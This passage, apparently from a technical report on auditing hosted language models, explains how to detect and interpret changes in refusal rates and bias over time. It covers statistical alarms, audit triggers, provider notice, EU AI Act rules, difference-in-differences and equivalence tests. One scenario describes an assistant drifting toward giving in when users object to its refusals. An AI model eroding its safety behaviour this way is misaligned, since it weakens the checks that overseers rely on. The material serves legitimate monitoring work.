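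### Checking whether an alarm matters for safety

A detected change may have nothing to do with safety. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on computer code, the test detected a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. An update meant to improve programming could therefore be flagged even if it didn't affect refusals. In a comparison of hosts on a coding benchmark, how much two sets of answers differed accounted for only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably just a new way of converting tokens into text, because the probabilities had stayed the same.

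After each alarm, the auditor can run a small, fixed set of safety prompts to check whether the system's safety behavior has changed. Most of the prompts should be borderline, since those are the most likely to get a different answer after an update. The auditor also needs recent baseline answers to the same prompts, and should have one judge label the old and new answers together.

Suppose the set has 100 prompts and the auditor runs it after two alarms:

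| Result for 100 prompts | April alarm | May alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before, answered after | 11 | 7 |
| Answered before, refused after | 2 | 5 |
| Outcomes that changed | 13 | 12 |
| Net fall in refusals, in points (95% interval) | 9 (2 to 16) | 2 (−5 to 9) |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.77 |

If the updates had no effect on safety, changes in each direction should be about equally common. The April result would then be unlikely, so the auditor should run the full audit. The May result gives no good evidence of a change, but it cannot rule out a drop of eight points, so the small set cannot replace a full audit.

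Counting changed outcomes alone would not have revealed the difference between April and May. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose measuring drift this way, as the share of requests for which a new version makes a different choice, such as answering instead of declining. That share would be 13% in April and 12% in May. They recommend using it to find requests that need a closer look, but warn that it doesn't capture changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same, such as an answer becoming more harmful. They also advise testing each update on fresh prompts as well as the fixed set.

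Refusals can change without triggering an alarm, because a new filter or routing rule may not affect the monitored prompts. The auditor should therefore also run the small set on a schedule, such as monthly. At GPT-4.1's prices, 100 short prompts with 500-token answers cost about 60 cents, not including the judge.

### How long an audit stays valid

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, sets a one-year limit on bias audits of hiring tools. A fixed period is easy to enforce because anyone can check the date on a report. It also prevents a company from avoiding audits by claiming nothing has changed.

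But hosted models often change in less than a year. If changes occur at random at the average rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, an endpoint has a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year, 19% in three months and 7% in one month. At Fireworks' rate, the chance in a year is 89%. Many of these changes may not affect the audited behaviour, and the rates come mostly from open models at third-party hosts, so they cannot be used to set the right audit interval for every service.

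Facchini's audits also show that a certificate can remain valid after the original access route to a model has closed. Facchini could not retest three models, which had become unavailable through that route between 14 May and 1 June 2026. A one-year certificate issued for any of them in September 2025 would have remained valid for more than three months after the model became unavailable.

### Relying on the provider's notice

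Facchini recommends tying new audits to events, such as a notice that the provider will retire a model or redirect its name. This works only if the provider gives notice in time. On 29 October 2026, Facchini examined the public documents of six companies and compared the notice they promised for standard models with what they had done:

| Company | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Gave 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
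| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Audited model still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1 on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None | Gave 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice only for OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI did not give a reason. Two cases are too few to show how often providers give less notice than they promise.

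The companies can also easily withdraw these promises, because they are in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. Anthropic's 60-day promise, for example, does not appear in its commercial terms. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

Only eight weeks after releasing gemini-3.7-flash, Google began redirecting requests for it to its successor. The old name still worked, so an auditor waiting for it to fail would have missed the change.

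Notice periods apply mainly to retiring or replacing a model. None of the documents includes a promise of warning before a change to filters, routing or hardware. OpenAI says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output, but it does not publish their dates.

### Choosing triggers for a new audit

The auditor can combine provider notices, statistical alarms and a maximum interval:

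| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The name now points to a different model | Run the full audit |
| The provider announces a new rule or filter | Test the affected topics and a sample of others |
| A statistical alarm goes off | Run the small safety set, then the full audit if the results changed |
| The auditor's judge changes | Relabel the stored answers |
| Nothing happens for three months | Run the full audit anyway |

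The three-month limit is a judgement call. A shorter limit makes sense for a host that changes its models often, or for a service where a loosened rule could do serious harm.

Facchini also lists a changed fingerprint as a trigger for repeating an audit, but the fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from OpenAI varied so much that the auditor would have to repeat audits constantly. Log probabilities are a better trigger because they measure the model's behaviour directly.

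### Evidence anchoring

According to Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, which part of an audit result expires depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation relying on the audit controls changes to the model. When the property belongs to the class but the evidence describes one model that a provider controls, the property can still hold after the evidence expires.

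Models from five companies preferred start-up founders from elite universities in all 16 of Facchini's runs with the original prompt, but the size of the preference varied. A regulator could still rely on the general finding after a model was retired, but not on the exact figure. Facchini therefore suggests auditing successive models from a provider for shared properties. The alternative is to give the organisation more control through stable versions, reliable notice of changes and a record of which model gave each answer.

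Refusal rates probably carry over less well than this preference. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, refusal scores rose from one generation to the next in one model family and fell in another. A general claim such as "models from this provider usually refuse to give bomb instructions" may hold across a whole class, but auditors need to measure a specific rate, such as "this service refuses 92% of these prompts", again after each change of model.

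The theory still needs independent testing because Facchini developed it after collecting the first two waves of data. The studies also cover only models that a provider controls. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers decides when that model changes, so it can repeat the audit before each update.

### EU rules on modified systems

The EU AI Act imposes both continuous duties and duties triggered by changes. According to Facchini, Article 72 requires the company that offers a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life. If the system is built on another company's general-purpose model, Article 25 leaves that model under the control of its original provider. Facchini found nothing in the Act that sets a notice period for changes to the underlying model.

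Under Article 43 of the Act's 2024 text, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the requirements, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A model provider's new filter could meet this definition, but the company that must arrange the assessment might not know about the filter. The statistical tests could alert the company to the change.

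### Testing updates before adopting them

A company that builds a product on a hosted model can test each new version before switching to it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that the company write down measurable requirements, group its test prompts by type of risk, and adopt the new version only if every group meets its threshold. The grouping matters because better results on one kind of task can hide a failure on another. In a safety audit, the groups could be self-harm, weapons and medical advice.

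Chishti and colleagues tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Output for tasks that required a fixed format changed more between versions than database and login code did. Sonnet 4's code for one database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain a single failure.

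They chose their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that setting them properly is an unsolved problem. It is harder when each group contains few prompts. If a company requires a 95% refusal rate and tests 25 prompts, a system can fail to refuse at most one. A system with a true refusal rate of 96% would be rejected 26% of the time, while one with a true rate of only 90% would be accepted 27% of the time.

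Testing before adoption also requires that the company can choose when to adopt a change. It can stay on an old snapshot until the new one passes, but it cannot stop the provider from changing a filter behind the snapshot it already uses. It can only detect that change afterwards and then adjust its prompts or switch to another model.

### Systems that keep learning in use

All of these methods assume that a model changes in separate steps. A system that updated its weights while serving users could change after every conversation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes such updates from a chatbot's memory of a user's name, which leaves the weights unchanged. It reported in January 2026 that weight updates during deployment were not yet happening at scale in frontier models.

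One of its scenarios involves a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses a security question, and many of them have legitimate reasons for asking. The assistant gradually learns to give in when people object, and its refusal rate falls without an attack or a decision by the provider.

If the refusal rate fell by 0.2 points a week, it would drop by more than ten points in a year, but an alarm that compares one day with the next would probably miss it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a limit on how far a system may move from its evaluated state and evaluating it again when it passes that limit. An auditor could apply such a limit by comparing each month's safety results with those of the last full audit.

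Frequent testing could also make the prompt list go out of date sooner, because the system might be trained on the audit conversations. Only the provider can prevent this, by keeping those conversations out of the training data.

The EU AI Act also makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. An unplanned, gradual loss of refusals would not obviously qualify.

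## Estimating how much of a difference drift could explain

Facchini audited the same snapshot of GPT-4.1 for bias in September 2025 and September 2026, and once more five weeks later. The case raises most of the problems an auditor faces in explaining a difference between two waves. The audit's methods also apply to refusal audits, but its effect sizes do not, because it measured how much money the model would invest in start-ups.

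### One snapshot audited three times

The 5,400 calls in each audit used one pitch and 36 founder names, each combined with elite and non-elite universities in the US, the UK and China. GPT-4.1 agreed to invest every time, so only the amount could vary.

Founders from elite universities got 16,950 euros more on average than other founders in 2025 and 12,966 euros more in 2026. Facchini reports such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The gap fell from d = 0.47 to 0.37, a change of −0.10 with a 95% interval from −0.17 to −0.03.

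The audit also measured eight other effects. The table compares other names with White American names and other universities with US universities. The last column is the size of the change over the year divided by the size of the change over the following five weeks.

| Effect on the amount (Cohen's d) | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 10.2 |
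| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 4.1 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 8.1 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 2.2 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 6.1 |

A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so changes this large across the whole set would rarely occur by chance. The joint test can detect several moderate changes even when no single one is clear. The evidence is slightly weaker than the p-value suggests, because joint tests of many effects can reject the null hypothesis too often when based on only 36 names.

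The average fall in the elite premium combines a drop from 29,269 to 17,629 euros for US universities with almost no change for British and Chinese ones. Facchini found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested again.

### Calls or founder names as the unit

The fall in the elite premium is significant if the unit of analysis is the call, with p = 0.029 after correcting for testing nine effects. If the unit is the founder name, p is 0.084 before the correction and 0.585 after it.

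Each name appears in 150 calls. More calls reduce the random variation in the answers, but they add no new names. If the premium fell a lot for some names and not for others, the average fall depends on which 36 names the auditor chose. Unlike the test by call, the test by name allows for this. The names do matter here, because in 2025 the average amounts for names of the same gender and origin had a standard deviation of 4,643 euros, compared with about 2,677 euros expected from random variation in the answers alone.

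Accounting for the names makes the test less sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the elite premium, Facchini needed a true change of 0.10 in the analysis by call and 0.18 in the analysis by name, before any correction. The analysis by name would therefore usually miss a real fall of 0.10, so its high p-value is not evidence that the premium stayed the same.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. The test by call supports a claim about these 36 names, but a claim about founders in general needs the test by name. The same choice arises if a refusal audit's 500 prompts are 50 harmful requests in ten wordings each. A drop of 25 refusals could come from 25 different requests, or from three if the model now answers two of them in all ten wordings and the third in five. An analysis that treats the 500 prompts as independent would not distinguish these cases, but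 one that uses the 50 requests as units would.

### Five weeks as a yardstick for a year

Facchini used the October replicate to judge whether a year's change was larger than the usual difference between two runs. The elite premium changed by about 0.10 in a year and 0.01 in five weeks. The two changes were similar in size for female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names, so Facchini could not rule out ordinary variation between runs there.

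The ratio of 10.2 is unreliable because its denominator, the five-week change in the elite premium, is so small. The published intervals imply that the true change could be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.08, so the true ratio could be little more than 1.

The nine ratios together are more informative. If the three runs differed only by ordinary variation of the same size, an effect would have a ratio of 4 or more about 14% of the time, so about one of the nine ratios should be that high, but four were. This supports a real change in the overall pattern, although the effects are not independent, since the five for names all use the same comparison group.

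An auditor cannot use one model's stability to judge how much another has drifted. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, more than GPT-4.1's changed in a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of its September run. Facchini repeated the audit only once for each model, which is too few runs to estimate how much any of them normally varies.

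### Successor models and a year's delay

Facchini's second study compared four models with their successors. A joint test of the nine effects found a difference in all four pairs. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, however, the old model's data came from September 2025 and the new model's from September 2026, so any difference in those pairs combines the change of model with whatever else changed during the year.

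Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium was 24,987 euros and GPT-4.1's was 12,966, a gap of 12,021. If Facchini had used GPT-4.1's result from the year before, the gap would have been 8,037 euros, a third smaller. Neither gap is firm evidence of a difference, because the same-day one had p = 0.60 after correction for 36 tests. The other three original models were no longer available through the same route, so nobody can now separate drift from differences between the models in those pairs. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing both models while the old one is still available.

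The choice of measure also affected the result. Mistral's elite premium rose from 0.23 to 0.51 in Cohen's d while the gap in euros fell from 24,084 to 19,691, because d divides the gap by the spread of the amounts, and the amounts had become much less spread out. With DeepSeek's new model, the gap in how often it funded elite and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. The gap in the amount among funded founders shrank from 30,435 to 9,403 euros, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported less bias.

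### Subtracting the control's change

Facchini ran no second system as a concurrent control. A new invented audit shows what one adds. It sends 500 harmful prompts to the target system and to a control in both months:

| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Control | 91% | 89% | −2 points |
| Difference | | | −3 points |

This calculation is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that the target would have fallen two points anyway, as the control did, and attributes only the other three points to the target.

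The subtraction gives the true effect only if the target's rate would also have fallen by two points without any change of its own, an assumption called parallel trends. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2022) expresses the observed difference as the sum of the true effect and the difference in trends. If something outside the target's own changes lowered its refusal rate by four points instead of two, the observed difference of −3 consists of a true effect of −1 and a difference in trends of −2.

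Two waves are not enough to test this assumption. The tutorial *Sensitivity Analysis for Parallel Trends in Difference-in-Differences Using honestdid in Stata* notes that checking it requires several periods before the change.

The assumption of parallel change also depends on the scale. Suppose a control's share of answered prompts rises from 2% to 4%, and the target starts at 20%. A parallel change would take the target to 22% if the auditor measures change in percentage points, or to 40% if the auditor measures it as a ratio. The two scales give similar results only when the systems start at similar rates, as they do in the table.

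The control also adds sampling noise. By the usual formula, the target's change of −5 points has a 95% interval from −9.1 to −0.9, which excludes zero. Subtracting the control's change gives −3 points, with an interval from −8.5 to 2.5, which includes zero.

Even when two audits clearly differ, auditors often cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the cause was a new safety rule, retraining or a serving fault.

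### Allowing the target to drift more than the control

The auditor can relax the parallel trends assumption by letting the target's nuisance drift, the part of its change that the comparison is not meant to measure, be M times the control's change. The remaining change is then −5 + 2M points. Parallel trends is the case M = 1.

| M | Nuisance drift in the target | Change left over | 95% interval, ignoring error in the control | 95% interval, including it |
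|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.0 | −9.1 to −0.9 | −9.1 to −0.9 |
| 0.45 | −0.9 | −4.1 | −8.2 to 0.0 | −8.5 to 0.3 |
| 1 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −7.1 to 1.1 | −8.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | −4.0 | −1.0 | −5.1 to 3.1 | −9.5 to 7.5 |
| 2.5 | −5.0 | 0.0 | −4.1 to 4.1 | −10.2 to 10.2 |

The estimated drop reaches zero at M = 2.5, but its interval already reaches zero near M = 0.45, or near 0.35 once it includes the error in the control. The result therefore holds only if the target was much less exposed than the control to whatever lowered the control's rate. M could also be negative, meaning that the same disturbance raised the target's refusals, in which case the target's own change was larger than five points.

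Pairing each prompt's March and June answers can strengthen the result without extra calls. The formula above treats the two months as if they used separate lists of prompts, but they used the same list. Suppose 35 prompts went from refused to answered and 10 went the other way. The interval for the target's change is then −7.6 to −2.4, and it reaches zero near M = 1.2 instead of 0.45, again ignoring error in the control.

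If the control's rate had not changed, multiplying that change by M would give zero, and the target would appear free of nuisance drift however large M was. But one comparison in which the control's rate happens not to change is not enough to estimate how much drift usually differs between the two systems.

### Using earlier waves to limit the drift

Rambachan and Roth solve this by using earlier periods. Suppose the auditor had also tested both systems in September and December. The target's change minus the control's was +1.5 points from September to December and −2.0 points from December to March, with no known change to either system. One of their restrictions assumes that the difference in trends from March to June was at most M̄ (M-bar) times the largest earlier difference. M̄ differs from M in that parallel trends is the case M̄ = 0.

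At M̄ = 1, drift could account for up to 2 points in either direction, so the true effect lies between −5 and −1. At M̄ = 1.5, drift could explain the whole difference of −3. Economists call this point, where the conclusion fails, the breakdown value. These figures ignore sampling error. When it is included, the invented result is not significant even at M̄ = 0.

Rambachan and Roth credit the idea to Manski and Pepper, who used past differences between states in this way to study laws on carrying guns. They added a way to calculate intervals that account for the error in the earlier differences, and released free software for it called HonestDiD. That error is large here, because each earlier difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the method to let researchers use the average earlier difference or another weighting instead of the largest.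 Using the average size of the two differences, 1.75 points, raises the breakdown value from 1.5 to 1.7.

The allowance also grows with time, since it applies to each step between waves. A comparison of March with September would cover two steps and allow twice as much drift. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends*, found this pattern in a study of French restaurants after a tax cut. The conclusion that profits rose in the first year held under a wide range of assumptions, but the conclusions about four years later depended more on which assumptions were made.

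The data alone cannot determine M or M̄, so Rambachan and Roth leave the choice to the researcher, who can use knowledge of possible disturbances, earlier periods without a known change, or groups that the change should not affect. For an audit, M̄ = 1 is reasonable if spring was much like autumn and winter. If the control's provider moved it to new chips in April, the earlier waves are little evidence of how far the two systems could drift apart. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) therefore suggests stating the assumption as part of the result. Its example is that expanding the US health programme Medicaid had a significant effect on insurance rates unless one allows for differences in trends up to twice as large as the largest one before the expansion.

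### Negative controls

Epidemiologists use a related check called a negative control, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that is subject to the same biases as the outcome being studied. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination among older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often during the flu season, but the difference was virtually the same before the season began, when the vaccine could hardly have helped. This was probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

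In an audit, harmless questions that no safety rule covers can play this part.

*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guide based on a framework by Lipsitch and colleagues, distinguishes between detecting a bias and correcting it. Detection requires that the same disturbance affect both the control and the main outcome. Subtracting the control's change, as in the invented audit, corrects the bias only if the disturbance also affects both by the same amount. The guide recommends naming the suspected biases and their expected direction in advance.

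A control whose measured result stays steady can also mislead. *Negative controls* warns that opposing biases can cancel out and that a biased control does not prove the main result is biased. Suppose a serving fault lowers a control system's refusal rate by two points and a new judge raises it by two, so the measured rate does not change. If the same fault lowers the target's rate by four points and the judge again adds two, the target's measured rate falls by two points for reasons unrelated to its safety policy.

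### What an E-value adds

The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result away. It works with ratios of risks. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it for a ratio R above 1 as

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

In one study, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants, which gives an E-value of 7.26. To explain the whole association, a confounder such as smoking would have to be linked to both formula feeding and death by a factor of 7.26 each, beyond the variables the study had measured. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

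In the invented audit, the share of harmful prompts that the target answered rose from 10% to 15%, a ratio of 1.5 with an E-value of 2.4. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. That end is 1.07, and its E-value is only 1.35, so a weak confounder could make the result compatible with no change.

The E-value is poorly suited to comparing two waves, partly because it depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The refusal rate fell from 90% to 85%, a ratio of 1.06 (90/85), which gives an E-value of 1.3. The answer rate rose from 10% to 15%, a ratio of 1.5, so the same data give an E-value of 2.4 when the auditor counts answers.

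A disturbance may also be entirely absent in one wave. The largest factor by which a confounder can distort a ratio is

B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

where a is its link with the outcome and b its link with the treatment, here the date of the wave. If a fault affects every call in June and none in March, b is infinite and B equals a. The fault would then need to make the system only 1.5 times as likely to answer, not 2.4 times. Many kinds of drift coincide with the date in this way, so an E-value can make a comparison of waves look more robust than it is.

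Finally, VanderWeele and Ding say that the E-value does not cover measurement error, which includes a change of judge.

An auditor who still wants to report an E-value can follow *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, which advises calculating it for both the estimate and its confidence interval, naming plausible confounders, and comparing the E-value with associations known from other research.

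### No significant change is not the same as no change

An auditor who wants to show that a system has stayed the same can use an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger change. The usual version runs one test against each end of the margin at the 5% level, and the system passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin. A high p-value from an ordinary test for a difference is not enough, because a small audit can miss even a large change.

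With a margin of 3 points either way, three comparisons would turn out as follows:

| Comparison | Change in refusals | Significant at 5%? | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 90% to 88% | −2.0 points | No | −9.3 to 5.3 | No |
| The control above, 500 prompts, 91% to 89% | −2.0 points | No | −5.1 to 1.1 | No |
| 5,000 prompts, 90% to 88.5% | −1.5 points | Yes | −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes |

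The last system has changed, but by too little to matter under this margin. The control's change in the invented audit is not significant, but the control has not been shown to be steady. If a system's true refusal rate stays at 90%, an auditor needs about 1,700 prompts per wave for an 80% chance of showing that the system is steady under this margin.

Facchini ran equivalence tests on the year's changes in GPT-4.1. With a margin of d = 0.20, five of the nine effects passed, including the elite premium, even though that premium had fallen significantly in the analysis by call. But 0.20 is more than two fifths of the premium's original 0.47, so a fairly large fall would still count as equivalent. With a margin of 0.10, no effect passed. The intervals for the name effects extended about 0.12 either side of the estimates, so those effects could hardly have passed even if nothing had changed.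 Facchini did not fix either margin in advance, and an auditor who sees the data first can choose a margin that gives the preferred answer.

Likewise, if earlier differences between target and control are not significant, that does not show that the two systems followed parallel trends. *Testing for equivalence of pre trends in Difference in Differences estimation* (2023) proposes testing whether those differences are negligible.

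### Wording the result

A strong result needs a control, earlier waves and an interval that stays away from zero even with a generous allowance for drift. Suppose the target had fallen from 90% to 78% and the control from 91% to 90%, with the same earlier waves as before. The auditor could write:

The target's refusal rate fell by 12 percentage points, while the control's rate fell by 1 point. The 11-point difference has a 95% interval from 5 to 17 points. The interval would reach zero only if unrelated drift had lowered the target's rate by about 5 points more than the control's. The largest such difference in the earlier waves was 2 points. The audit does not show which part of the service changed.

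The original invented audit gives a weak result:

> Refusals fell by 5 percentage points, from 90% to 85%, while the control fell by 2 points. The 95% interval for the difference between these changes runs from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 2.5. The service may have started to refuse less, but chance or ordinary drift could explain the whole difference.

Without a control, the auditor has nothing to multiply by M. A sensitivity analysis can still state how much drift would overturn the result, but not whether that much drift occurred. If the judge has also changed and the old answers are gone, the comparison is undecidable:

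The audits recorded refusal rates of 90% in March and 85% in June. The judge changed in May, and the auditor ran no control in either month and did not keep the March answers. These results cannot show whether the service changed, because a 5-point shift from the new judge, or from any other cause outside the service, would account for the whole difference.
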